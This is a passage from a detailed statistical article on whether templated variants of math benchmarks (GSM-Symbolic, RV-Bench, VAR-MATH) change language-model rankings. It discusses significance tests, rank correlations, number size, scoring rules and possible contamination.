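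Ivanova and colleagues object that the test treats 87% as an exact figure, when it is a measurement from only 100 questions and has a much larger error than the average of 50 sets. They used Fisher's exact test instead, which calculates how often chance would split the right answers this unevenly between originals and variants if the model were equally good at both. In an ordinary comparison of two percentages, which is close to Fisher's test here, Gemma2-9b-it's drop shrinks from 19 standard errors to 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

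In their test, only four of the 25 models did significantly better or worse on the variants. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse, and Llama3-8b did better. The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b depend on the suspect rows.

The objection is right, but Fisher's test is too cautious here because it treats the originals and the variants as unrelated samples of questions, when both come from the same 100 templates. A middle course is to use the spread between sets as the standard error of the score on the originals, since the originals are one more set of 100 questions from those templates. Gemma2-9b-it's drop is then 2.6 standard errors, and seven of the 20 models have drops that are significant at the 5% level.

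Ivanova and colleagues also tested the models jointly. Because related models tend to behave alike, they picked seven models, one from each family, and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the seven changes in score by size, ignoring direction, and checks whether the gains are too few and too small to be chance. When they used the largest model of each family, only Llama3-8b-instruct improved on the variants, and its gain was the second-smallest of the seven changes. This result was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. The evidence was weaker when they used the smallest models. They conclude that models in general probably did worse on the variants, and that contamination, larger numbers or poor reasoning could each be the cause.

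In the revised appendix to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a question would solve every version of it, and one that didn't would solve none. Their analogy is a pupil who takes a test of ten grade-school and ten high-school questions and always solves only the grade-school ones. The pupil scores 50% every time, and it would be silly to describe this as 20 coin flips. They then show that Gemma2-9b, unlike the pupil, sometimes fails a question that it solved in the original form, even when only the names change.

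This is a fair point about what counts as understanding, but it weakens their own t-test. If Gemma2-9b solves some renamed versions of a question and fails others, it might as easily have failed the original. Its 87% then includes some luck, as Ivanova and colleagues said. The argument about understanding matters little for ranking anyway, because a leaderboard can be accurate even if none of its models reason as a mathematician would.

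### A re-test of 20 open models

Neither side in that exchange had published results for individual questions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, by another team, reruns 20 of the 21 open models and analyzes the results with a method that uses the pairing of original questions with their variants. It does not include the OpenAI models.

A mixed-effects regression, fitted separately for each language model, predicts the odds of a right answer from whether the question is an original or a variant and from a baseline difficulty for each template. This compares each original with its own 50 variants, so a hard template doesn't count as evidence of a drop. To measure the uncertainty, the team bootstrapped the templates, drawing 100 with repeats allowed 2,000 times and refitting the regression each time.

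Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points, close to the 5.0 in the original study. Eight of the drops were significant at the 5% level. Because 20 tests at that level produce one false positive on average when there are no real differences, the team also applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold for each test. Only Phi-2's drop remained significant after the correction.

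The other models may also have been affected, because with 100 originals a drop of several points can easily miss the threshold. Llama3-8b-instruct missed it with a drop of 7.1 points, even though Mathstral-7b is among the eight with a drop of 6.9. Luck on individual models can't easily explain why nearly every model's score fell, although the models all answered the same originals and may have shared some luck there.

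In the new run, the two rankings have a Spearman's rho of 0.97 and a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and ten of the 190 pairs of models switch order. Luck on the original questions, estimated as before, would switch about six. Most of the excess involves Phi-2, which falls from 9th to 13th and is in four of the ten switched pairs, compared with about one expected from luck. The other 19 models have six switched pairs among them, compared with about five expected from luck.

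Phi-2's fall in the second study is the best candidate for a real rank change in either version of the experiment. It solved 60% of the original questions and 39.7% of the variants, going from 12 points ahead of Gemma-7b to eight points behind. In the first study, however, it ranked 14th out of 20 on both sets. Its variant scores in the two studies are almost the same (41.4% and 39.7%), but it solved 53 of the original questions in the first study and 60 in the second. The rank change therefore depends partly on which study's score for the original questions one uses.

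### Larger numbers in the variants

The re-test also showed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, a difference unrelated to memorisation. The team collected all the whole numbers written as digits in the two groups of questions and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic compares the share of each group's numbers that falls below a cutoff, such as 50, and takes the largest gap between the two shares at any cutoff. The gap was 0.12, or 12 percentage points, which would almost never arise by chance with this many numbers.

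Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, though they noted that the variants had more three-digit answers. They also checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference adds up because a solution usually needs several equations. With four, the chance of getting all of them right would be 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. The 2.3-point difference is a noticeable part of the model's 7.9-point drop.

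To estimate the effect for each model, the re-test gives every question a number load, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The original question about the child's toys contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its load is 5.1. One of its variants contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, so its load is 7.4. For Phi-2, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76, so this variant would have about 54% of the original's odds. If Phi-2 had a 60% chance of answering the original correctly, it would have about a 45% chance on the variant.

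The team added the number load to the regressions for the eight models with significant drops. Larger numbers significantly reduced accuracy for four of them, and adjusting for the load made the drop non-significant for four, mostly but not entirely the same ones. However, a drop can lose significance without shrinking much. Gemma-2b's odds of a correct answer on the variants were 0.42 times its odds on the originals before the adjustment and 0.49 times afterwards. For Phi-3.5-mini the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers seem to explain a good part of its drop. The ratio hardly changed for Gemma2-9b, Mathstral-7b and Llama3-8b.

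### Asking for code instead of an answer

A more direct way to remove arithmetic mistakes is to let a computer do the arithmetic. The re-test included two prompts whose worked examples were short Python functions. The language model had to write a similar function, and an ordinary program ran it to get the answer. The team also tried two prompts with solutions in words, one with plain rewording and one that first listed the known quantities and what to find. The table gives results for the same eight models, with average score drops calculated from the published scores.

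| Prompt | Average score drop | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2 points | 8 |
| Reworded | 4.0 points | 2 |
| Reworded, with quantities listed | 3.2 points | 1 |
| Code | −0.4 points | 1 |
| Code, with quantities listed | 1.3 points | 0 |

The drop nearly disappears when the models write code, but some of that improvement would have happened with any new prompt. The team chose these eight models because their drops were large with the original prompt, so some of them had probably been lucky on the original questions, and that luck only partly carries over to a different prompt. Simply rewording the prompt more than halved the average drop without making the arithmetic any easier. It is therefore fairer to compare the code prompts with the reworded ones, which puts the gain from code at about two to four points.

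Phi-2 is the clearest case. It lost 17.0 points on the variants when the prompt listed the quantities but kept the solution in words. It gained 3.6 points with the plain code prompt and lost 2.2 with the other code prompt. Its fall in rank among the eight models also disappeared. The team attributes Phi-2's trouble to arithmetic with larger numbers, which fits the figures, but some of its failures were not simply arithmetic errors. In one variant, a man hires a car for six hours. The first hour is free, the second costs $13, and each later hour costs twice as much as the second. Phi-2 instead doubled the price every hour and continued past the fortieth hour.

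The re-test team suspects that two other models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, were repeating patterns from their training data. Their scores fell significantly only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little effect on them with that prompt. This is a guess from behaviour alone, and the team says that confirming it would take a study of the models' internal workings. If the guess is right, the original questions should have inflated these two models' ranks in particular. In the re-run, Gemma2-9b kept its place and Mathstral-7b fell one.

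### Whether some models dropped more than others

Both sides of the dispute test whether each model's score fell, but neither tests whether some models' scores fell by more than others, which could change the order of the models.

The published figures allow a rough test of whether all 20 models had the same drop in score. The test adds up the squares of each model's distance, in standard errors, from the single drop that best fits them all. If the drops were equal, the total would be about 19, one less than the number of models, and would exceed 30 only 5% of the time. For the original study, the total is 34 when the spread between sets is used as the error of each score on the original questions, so by this measure the drops are unequal.

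But that calculation is in percentage points, and a model that already scores 95% has little room to drop. Repeating it with odds brings the total down to 19, exactly what chance would produce. The results are consistent with new names and numbers multiplying every model's odds of a right answer by about 0.72, which would lower every score without changing the order. A model at 80% on the originals would drop to 74%, and a model at 95% would drop to 93%.

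For the re-run, the regressions already give each model's drop as an odds ratio with an interval. Testing whether the drops differ between models gives a total of 27, which is suggestive but below the threshold of 30. Without Phi-2, the total is 15, and 18 would be expected by chance. Phi-2 differs from the rest by more than three standard errors, which is unusual even for the most extreme of 20 models.

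These totals treat the models' errors as independent. The test would be less sensitive if the models tended to fail on the same variants, and 100 original questions is a small sample, so the test could have missed real differences of a few points.

If each model had its own characteristic drop, a model with a large drop in one study should also have a large drop in the other. Across the 15 models the two studies share, excluding the suspect rows, the correlation between drops is 0.56, but it falls to 0.31 without Phi-2. Even this may overstate the agreement, because both studies used the same 100 original questions, and a model that happened to do unusually well on them would show a large drop both times.

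The two teams' scores on the same original questions differ by up to 11 points for these 15 models, and by 22 points for Gemma2-2b, one of the base models left out. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* suggests that updated model files or small details of the prompt could be responsible. Of the 105 pairs that the 15 models form, the two teams ranked five in a different order on the original questions. New names and numbers reversed two pairs in the first study and six in the second, so they changed the ranking about as much as a second team's rerun of the original questions did.

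## RV-Bench: MATH questions with random values

GSM8K is easy for strong models, which leaves little room for their order to change. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to harder material, using competition problems from MATH and LeetCode programming puzzles rewritten as mathematics questions. Their benchmark, RV-Bench, which they presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, covers 33 models, the newest from early 2025. The leaderboard ranks the models by their scores on the variants but also lists their scores on the originals, which is enough to calculate the rank changes.

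### One program per question

The team sampled 250 questions from the MATH test set and 250 from LeetCode, and ended up with 115 working templates from each. Six graduate students wrote the templates as short programs, much as Srivastava and colleagues had done. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 drafted some of the code for the students to correct, although both models were also tested on the benchmark. Each program produced five variants, so each half of the benchmark has 115 originals and 575 variants.

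In one of the original MATH questions, triangle ABC has a right angle at B, with AB = 10 and BC = 24, and M is the midpoint of AC. The task is to find the cosine of angle ABM. The midpoint of a right triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners, so AM = BM and angle ABM equals the angle at A. The cosine of that angle is AB/AC. Since AC = √(100 + 576) = 26, the answer is 10/26, or 5/13.

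The program that Hong and colleagues give for this question draws AB and BC separately from the whole numbers 5 to 30 and returns AB/AC to two decimal places. The answer is 0.85 when AB = 16 and BC = 10, and 0.27 when AB = 6 and BC = 21.

The geometry is the same each time, but only 24 of the 676 possible pairs of sides make AC a whole number, as it is in the original. Nearly every variant therefore requires an irrational square root and a rounded division, and the original required neither. Answers are scored by exact text match, so a model that stops at 8/√89 instead of 0.85 gets no credit.

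### Keeping the difficulty level

The students followed three rules when they set the ranges. Values should vary by a similar amount in every question, numbers that strongly affect the difficulty may stay fixed, and hard questions should have narrower ranges than easy ones.

The team's worked example shows how hard this is to achieve. The original question asks for the probability that two dice sum to 4, which requires listing three cases out of 36. The program randomly picks two, three or four dice and any possible total. Three dice summing to 9 means counting 25 cases out of 216, and four dice summing to 14 means counting 146 out of 1,296.

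To check whether the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, Hong and colleagues sorted the mistakes of five models into misread questions, faulty logic and wrong calculations. Calculation errors made up about a quarter of the mistakes on both the originals and the variants, so the researchers concluded that the arithmetic was not noticeably harder. But the models made more mistakes on the variants, so a constant share still means more calculation errors. The percentages imply that GPT-4o made calculation errors on 7.4% of the originals and 9.2% of the variants, over both halves of the benchmark. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 2.2% to 4.1%. Misreadings and faulty logic also increased, as they would if the variants were harder in general.

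Much of the drop among the strongest models seems to come from a few templates. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 MATH originals but failed at least four of the five variants on seven templates, which account for at least 28 of its 43 failed variants. Each of the top 14 models on the leaderboard has five to ten such MATH templates. The models may mostly be failing the same ones, either because the variants are much harder than the original or because the program's answer is wrong. If so, these templates would lower all the strong models' scores by similar amounts and leave their ranking unchanged.

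### How far the MATH ranking moved

All 33 models scored lower on the MATH variants than on the originals. The average drop was 9.9 points, twice the drop on GSM-Symbolic. The table shows the 19 models that hold the top 19 places in both rankings, and tied models again share the average of their places. None of the other 14 models moves more than two places.

| Model | Originals | Rank | Variants (average score) | Rank | Rank change | All-variants score | Rank |
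|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 1 | 92.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 down | 85.2% | 1 |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 2 | 92.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 up | 82.6% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 92.2% | 3.5 | 84.2% | 4 | 0.5 down | 71.3% | 4 |
| GLM-Zero-Preview | 92.2% | 3.5 | 83.1% | 7 | 3.5 down | 65.2% | 6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 91.3% | 5 | 83.8% | 6 | 1 down | 60.9% | 11 |
| o1-mini | 90.4% | 6.5 | 84.0% | 5 | 1.5 up | 67.8% | 5 |
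| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.4% | 6.5 | 80.0% | 11 | 4.5 down | 61.7% | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.6% | 8 | 85.0% | 3 | 5 up | 72.2% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% | 9.5 | 80.3% | 10 | 0.5 down | 63.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 88.7% | 9.5 | 81.4% | 8 | 1.5 up | 63.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8% | 11.5 | 81.0% | 9 | 2.5 up | 62.6% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 11.5 | 72.7% | 16 | 4.5 down | 51.3% | 17 |
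| GLM-4-Plus | 86.1% | 13 | 77.9% | 12 | 1 up | 53.9% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 14.5 | 76.7% | 13 | 1.5 up | 57.4% | 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.5% | 14.5 | 74.4% | 15 | 0.5 down | 52.2% | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.6% | 16 | 67.7% | 19 | 3 down | 43.5% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 17 | 71.7% | 18 | 1 down | 52.2% | 15.5 |
| o1-preview | 80.9% | 18 | 75.8% | 14 | 4 up | 42.6% | 19 |
| Phi-4 | 77.4% | 19 | 72.0% | 17 | 2 up | 53.0% | 14 |

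Spearman's rho over all 33 models is 0.98 and Kendall's tau is 0.89. The largest rank change is DeepSeek-V3's rise of five places. Of the 528 pairs of models, 26 flip, and 22 of those flips are among the 19 models in the table. (One score looks wrong. Mathstral's 59.17% on the originals is impossible with 115 questions but matches 71 out of 120, the number of MATH templates before the final checks. Correcting it would change one flip at most.)

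### Which moves could be luck

Each of the 115 original questions is worth 0.87 percentage points. The ten models ranked 3rd to 12th on these questions solved between 101 and 106 of them, so five questions separate Gemini 2.0 Pro from Qwen2.5-Math. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two scores near 90% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 2.8 points, or roughly three questions.

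*Benchmarking Large Language Models via Random Variables* (2025), an earlier version of the study, measured part of this error directly by running four models on 50 sets of MATH variants, each with one variant per template. The standard deviation between sets was 1.7 points for DeepSeek-V3 and between 3.3 and 3.5 for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these models on a single set would be 3.7 to 4.8 points, so 2.8 is a cautious figure for most pairs.

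DeepSeek-V3's rise could easily be luck. It solved three fewer original questions than Gemini 2.0 Pro and GLM-Zero-Preview, and it led the next four models on the variants by less than two points. If Qwen2.5-32B had missed three more original questions, it would have tied for about 11th on them, which is where it placed on the variants. With three more right answers, o1-preview would have tied GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B in the middle of the table.

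The result for Qwen2.5-Math, a small model specialised in mathematics, is harder to dismiss. It solved 101 of the original questions, while Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, which scored about as well on the variants, solved 93 on average. The difference of eight questions is seven points, with a standard error of nearly four. Luck would produce a gap of that size for two or three models out of 33, so this is only weak evidence of a real fall. Training on the MATH test questions is one possible cause of such a fall.

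The total number of flips is also about what luck would produce. An estimate like the one for GSM-Symbolic gives a little under 30 flips from luck on the originals, and 26 occurred. The estimate assumes that every model's odds of a right answer fall by the same factor and that each difference has a standard error of 2.8 points.

### A wide field and a narrow one

The rho of 0.98 depends heavily on the wide range of the models' scores on the original questions, from 39% to 100%. Among the 16 models that scored best on the originals, rho is 0.87. Among the models ranked 3rd to 12th, it is 0.57, so the original questions give only a rough idea of the order of those ten.

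Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found correlations for newer models like those for the top 16. In *VeRA*, they had a language model write the templates and tested 16 models of the GPT-5 generation five times on each question. Rho between the original questions and their variants was 0.81 for the 2024 AIME, 0.88 for the 2025 AIME and 0.87 for Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set of problems that are at least as hard. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth on the original 2024 AIME to twelfth on its variants.

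Rank correlation can be low even when the average score does not drop. Their lowest correlation, 0.71, was on GSM8K, where the average score was slightly higher on the variants. The models averaged about 95% on both versions, so small differences were enough to reorder them.

### Why weaker models lose more points

Hong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.72 between a model's score on the MATH variants and its drop from the original questions. Models above 80% on the variants lost about seven points on average, and those near 50% lost 12 or 13. The gap between the best and worst models grows from 61 points on the originals to 68 on the variants, and when scores spread out because weaker models lose more, the ranking mostly stays the same.

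A model that is lucky on the variants gets both a higher variant score and a smaller drop, so even equally good models would show a negative correlation between the two. Luck accounts for only about 5% of the covariance here, because the models differ so much. With five variants per template, luck moves a variant score by about 1.5 points, while the standard deviation of the variant scores across models is 18 points.

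Correlating the drop with the *original* score reverses the bias, because luck on the original questions raises both. The correlation is still −0.62, and it is −0.67 with the average of the two scores, so the pattern is mostly real.

The median model's odds of a right answer on the variants are 0.57 times its odds on the originals. Applying that factor to every model would lower a score of 90% by about 6 points, 80% by 10 or 11 and 60% by 14, which is close to the observed pattern. A common factor therefore explains most of the drops, as on GSM-Symbolic. Weaker models' larger drops in points don't show that they rely more on the original questions, and measured in odds, the strongest models lose slightly more than the weakest.

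On the LeetCode half, the correlation is only −0.14. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which they think teaches models to handle questions like those in MATH but helps little with unfamiliar material. A simpler explanation is that most LeetCode scores are between 30% and 75%, a range where reducing every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor lowers all their scores by nearly the same number of points.

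### Ranking by all five variants

A few models change places when the ranking uses the all-variants score instead of the average score. Every model's all-variants score is lower because errors add up over the five variants. QwQ-32B-Preview falls from 6th to 11th and o1-preview from 14th to 19th. Rho is 0.98 between the two variant rankings and 0.96 between the original ranking and the all-variants ranking.

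GPT-4o and o1-preview have almost the same average score, 76.7% and 75.8%, but GPT-4o solved all five variants of 57.4% of the templates and o1-preview of only 42.6%. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every template, they would have solved all five variants of about 27% and 25% of the templates. Both models therefore fail repeatedly on certain templates, but o1-preview's errors are spread over more templates.

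o1-preview's results may be unreliable. It solved fewer MATH originals than Qwen2.5-3B, which has only three billion parameters, yet Hong and colleagues cite a score of nearly 95% on MATH for OpenAI's o1. If o1-preview sometimes wrote its answers in a form that the exact text match rejected, that would explain both the low score and the scattered failures. This explanation is a guess, but the possibility makes o1-preview's place in any of the three rankings hard to interpret.

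The choice of score matters less with more templates. *UGMathBench* (2025) has about 5,000 undergraduate problems with three variants each, and reports results for 23 models. Switching from the average score to the all-variants score reverses the order of four of the 253 pairs of models, and no model moves more than one place. All three Yi-1.5 models drop a place, which suggests a small but real difference in consistency. The problems come from a university's homework system that already randomises them, so there are no fixed originals to compare the variants with.

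### The LeetCode half

LeetCode problems normally ask for a program. The students turned them into questions with a single answer, such as how many ways there are to share six candies among four children if nobody gets more than two (the answer is 10). For the original version of each question, they used the values from the example that LeetCode prints under the problem.

The ranking is slightly less stable here. Rho is 0.96, tau is 0.86 and 34 pairs flip. The top three, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, keep their places. QwQ-32B-Preview moves the most, rising from 13th to 7th, while Qwen2.5-7B's base version and Llama-3.2-3B each fall five places. Scores are lower on this half, so luck has more effect. A model scoring 60% has a standard error of 4.6 points, and five more correct answers would lift the 13th-placed model into a tie for 8th.

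The prompt for this half also contained a mistake in one of its four worked examples. The example gives five as the number of ways to climb three stairs in steps of one or two. The correct answer is three, and five is the answer for four stairs. Every model received the same prompt, so the mistake affects the ranking only if it misled some models more than others.

On the LeetCode questions, the average score dropped by 9.8 points, almost the same as on MATH. Hong and colleagues chose LeetCode because models were unlikely to have seen its problems posed as mathematics questions. If that is right, scores can drop by about ten points even when models haven't memorised the questions. However, LeetCode's examples and their answers are public, and example values tend to be small and simple, so memorisation and easier original questions could both have contributed to the drop.

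If some models were especially dependent on the original values, they should have large drops on both the MATH and LeetCode halves. The correlation between a model's two drops is 0.21, too low to distinguish from zero with 33 models. Qwen2.5-Math is an exception, with the largest drop on MATH (15.1 points) and one of the largest on LeetCode (16.9). That makes luck on the original MATH questions a less likely explanation for its drop there, but also suggests a weakness that isn't specific to MATH.

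### Two versions of the same benchmark

The January 2025 version of RV-Bench had fewer templates than the final version and included 29 models, 26 of which are in both. The two versions' rankings of these 26 models on MATH variants have a rho of 0.89. Within the final version, the rankings of the same models on originals and variants agree more closely, with a rho of 0.98.

Some scores changed greatly between versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 64.2% to 80.3% and from a tie for 12th to 5th among the shared models, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.9% to 71.7% and from 3rd to 11th. A new draw of values would typically move a score by only about two points, so the templates, the model versions or the scoring must also have changed. Together, these changes affected the ranking more than replacing the original numbers did.

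## VAR-MATH: AMC and AIME questions with several values each

Developers of reasoning models often report results on sets of only 30 or 40 mathematics contest questions, where one question can change a ranking. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) makes templates from three of these sets. AMC23 has 40 questions from the 2023 AMC, and AIME24 and AIME25 have 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

Yao and colleagues wanted to know what models learn from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts practice problems and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, usually given for a right answer. Other researchers had found that even random rewards could raise some models' scores. Yao and colleagues suspected that the training was fitting models to the particular numbers in well-known questions.

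### The models and the scoring

The study covers 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Nine are open models. Two of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, are base models, and the other seven were trained from them with reinforcement learning. The other four models are much larger: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Seed-Thinking, Qwen3-235B and o4-mini-high.

The open models answered every question 16 times, and the large ones answered once. For the open models, the team used a bootstrap that draws one of the 16 answers to each question, scores the result like a single run, and repeats the draw many times. The published score and standard deviation are the average and spread of the scores from these draws. That standard deviation measures how much a single run's score varies by chance. The average of 16 runs has a standard error about a quarter as large. Neither figure includes the template error, because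 the bootstrap never redraws the questions.

### A lottery with more numbers

In one AIME24 question, Jen enters a lottery by picking four different numbers from 1 to 10, and the lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers are drawn, and the grand prize if all four are. Solvers must find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. The answer is m + n, where m/n is that probability in lowest terms.

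The template replaces the 10 with N, which can be anything from 10 to 20. The formula comes from counting the draws that win Jen a prize.

1. Exactly two of her numbers come up in 6 × (N − 4)(N − 5)/2 draws, because there are six ways to choose two of her four numbers.
2. Exactly three come up in 4 × (N − 4) draws.
3. All four come up in one draw.

The total is (3N − 11)(N − 4) + 1. Only one of these draws wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1 over the total, and m + n is (3N − 11)(N − 4) + 2. For N = 10 this gives 19 × 6 + 2 = 116, the original answer. For N = 15 it gives 34 × 11 + 2 = 376.

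This template, as Yao and colleagues print it, has a flaw. The original question describes the numbers as {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}, and the template replaces only the last of them. With N = 15 the set becomes {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 15}. Read literally, that set still has ten members, so the right answer would still be 116. A model that reads it literally would therefore be marked wrong for the same answer as a model that had memorized 116 from its training data. Each template accounts for 3.3 points on AIME24.

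Other templates change the questions less than they seem to. In an AIME25 geometry question, the hard step is to find the height of a triangle, but the height is 24 in every variant and only the base changes. Three of the 11 AMC23 templates that the team prints have the same answer whatever the values, so a memorised answer still works. All 11 allow the original values, so some of the variants are probably the original questions.

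The team could vary 37 of the 40 questions in AMC23, 24 of the 30 in AIME24 and 25 of the 30 in AIME25. They seem to have kept the rest unchanged, since their sets have 126 questions for AIME24 (24 × 5 + 6) and 130 for AIME25 (25 × 5 + 5), which fits five versions of each varied question and one of each of the others. If so, a fifth of the AIME24 variant score comes from unchanged questions, and the drop on the other 24 is about 1.25 times the published drop.

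### The headline declines

According to the paper's abstract, models trained with reinforcement learning lost 47.9% of their AMC23 score, 58.8% of their AIME24 score and 72.9% of their AIME25 score. These are relative declines from the score on the original questions to the *all-variants* score, averaged over the six models with seven billion parameters. On the average score, the same six models declined by 15% on AMC23 (about eight percentage points) and 16% on AIME24 (about four percentage points).

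Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the six, is a base model that had no reinforcement learning. Its AMC23 decline is the largest, from 36.9% to an all-variants score of 2.0%, a relative drop of 94.5%. Without it, the average AMC23 decline is 38.5%.

The bigger problem is that a model needs one right answer to get credit for an original question but up to five for a template. A fairer baseline would require several right answers to the original question too. The team did not publish such a score, but their standard deviations allow an estimate.

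Skywork-OR1 scored 73.9% on the 40 original AMC23 questions, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs. If p is its chance of solving a given question in one run, the variance of a one-run score multiplied by the number of questions is the average of p(1 − p), which here is 0.054² × 40, or 0.117. The chance of solving the same question twice is p², which equals p − p(1 − p), so its average is 0.739 − 0.117 = 0.622. Requiring two right answers would therefore lower Skywork-OR1's score from 73.9% to 62.2% with no change to the questions.

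Across the six models, that requirement alone produces an average relative decline of 19%, larger than the decline the new values caused in the average score. Extending the estimate to five right answers requires an assumption about how p varies between questions. If p follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the average decline is about 37%. This rough estimate suggests that about three-quarters of the 47.9% decline would have appeared if the team had asked the original questions five times. Skywork-OR1 and Light-R1 did better on five variants than the estimate predicts for five attempts at the originals.

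VAR-MATH also presents its variants as a more stable test because scores vary less between runs. On AMC23, the standard deviation between runs, averaged over the nine open models, is 4.6 points on the originals and 2.4 on the variants. Averaging four or five answers per template should roughly halve the standard deviation, as would averaging four or five runs of the original questions.

### Rank changes on AMC23

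The four large models all scored 100% on the original AMC23 questions. The variants break this tie, but each of these models had only one run, so their new order depends on very few answers. They still hold the top four places. The table shows the other nine models.

| Model | Originals | Rank | Average score | Rank | All-variants score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 5 | 85.7% | 5 | 69.8% | 5 |
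| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7% | 6 | 73.9% | 7 | 51.5% | 8 |
| Light-R1 | 78.6% | 7 | 75.8% | 6 | 54.9% | 7 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 73.9% | 8 | 72.0% | 8 | 57.0% | 6 |
| Oat-Zero | 65.6% | 9 | 54.4% | 9 | 36.8% | 9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 61.4% | 10 | 52.2% | 10 | 33.6% | 10 |
| Eurus-2 | 58.3% | 11 | 49.9% | 11 | 28.9% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9% | 12 | 22.7% | 13 | 2.0% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4% | 13 | 27.4% | 12 | 3.1% | 12 |

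On the average score, two of the 36 pairs of models swap order, and both are pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Spearman's rho for these nine models is 0.97 and Kendall's tau is 0.89. On the all-variants score, four pairs swap order, rho is 0.92 and tau is 0.78.

The two extra flips come from the scoring rule. SRPO-Qwen-32B falls below Light-R1 on both scores, but it falls below Skywork-OR1 only on the all-variants score and is still 1.9 points ahead on the average score. Skywork-OR1's errors are concentrated in fewer templates, so it gets every variant right on more templates. Skywork-OR1 passes Light-R1 for the same reason.

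The two base models at the bottom of the table have all-variants scores 1.1 points apart, less than half a question out of 40. Both scores are so low that they could come from a few lucky answers to the three unvaried questions, which need only one right answer each.

### Rank changes on the AIME

The four large models again lead on AIME24, and the table gives average scores for the other nine.

| Model | Originals | Rank | Variants | Rank | Score drop |
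|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 5 | 47.0% | 6 | 8.6 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7% | 6 | 50.9% | 5 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.5% | 7 | 39.0% | 8 | 2.5 |
| Light-R1 | 40.8% | 8 | 40.5% | 7 | 0.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 34.0% | 9 | 22.4% | 9 | 11.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 23.8% | 10 | 20.4% | 10 | 3.4 |
| Eurus-2 | 15.8% | 11 | 13.3% | 11 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.8% | 12 | 8.0% | 12.5 | 2.8 |
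| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.8% | 13 | 8.0% | 12.5 | 0.8 |

Two pairs of neighbouring models swap places and one pair becomes tied. Rho is 0.96 and tau is 0.87. On AIME25, too, models swap places only with their neighbours on the average score.

Oat-Zero's AIME24 score falls by about a third, the largest drop in the table, but its rank doesn't change. It led SimpleRL-Zoo by 10.2 points on the original questions and lost 8.2 points more than SimpleRL-Zoo did, so it still leads by two points.

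### Luck in the runs and luck in the questions

The moves on AMC23 look small compared with the published standard deviations. SRPO-Qwen-32B's all-variants score is 5.5 points below Skywork-OR1's, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 3.6. If each model had answered every variant only once, they would have ranked in the opposite order by chance about one time in six.

With 16 answers to each question, run-to-run luck mostly averages out. SRPO-Qwen-32B's average score drops ten points more than Light-R1's, and the standard error of that difference from run-to-run luck is about two points. So the difference is real for these 40 templates and the values drawn.

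It may not hold for other questions. Suppose that when the numbers change, the shift in a model's chance of solving a template typically differs from that model's average shift by 25 points. The difference between two models' score drops then has a standard error of 5.6 points on 40 templates and 6.5 on 30. The ten-point difference between SRPO-Qwen-32B and Light-R1 is 1.8 standard errors, and the 11.3-point difference between Oat-Zero and Light-R1 on AIME24 is 1.7. Under this assumption, a difference on an AIME set would have to be about 13 points, or two standard errors, before chance in the choice of questions became an unlikely explanation. Calculating the actual standard errors would require results for each question.

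The limit on answer length moved Light-R1 at least as far as the new numbers did. The team stopped the 7B models after 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) per answer but allowed the 32B models 32,768. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested several of the same models and gave Light-R1 the longer limit. It scored 53.0% on AIME24 and 90.0% on AMC23, compared with 40.8% and 78.6% in VAR-MATH. Those scores would lift it from 8th to 6th in the AIME24 table and from 7th to 6th in the AMC23 one. The two teams' setups differed in other ways, but Light-R1 writes long solutions, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that cutting such solutions short lowers accuracy.

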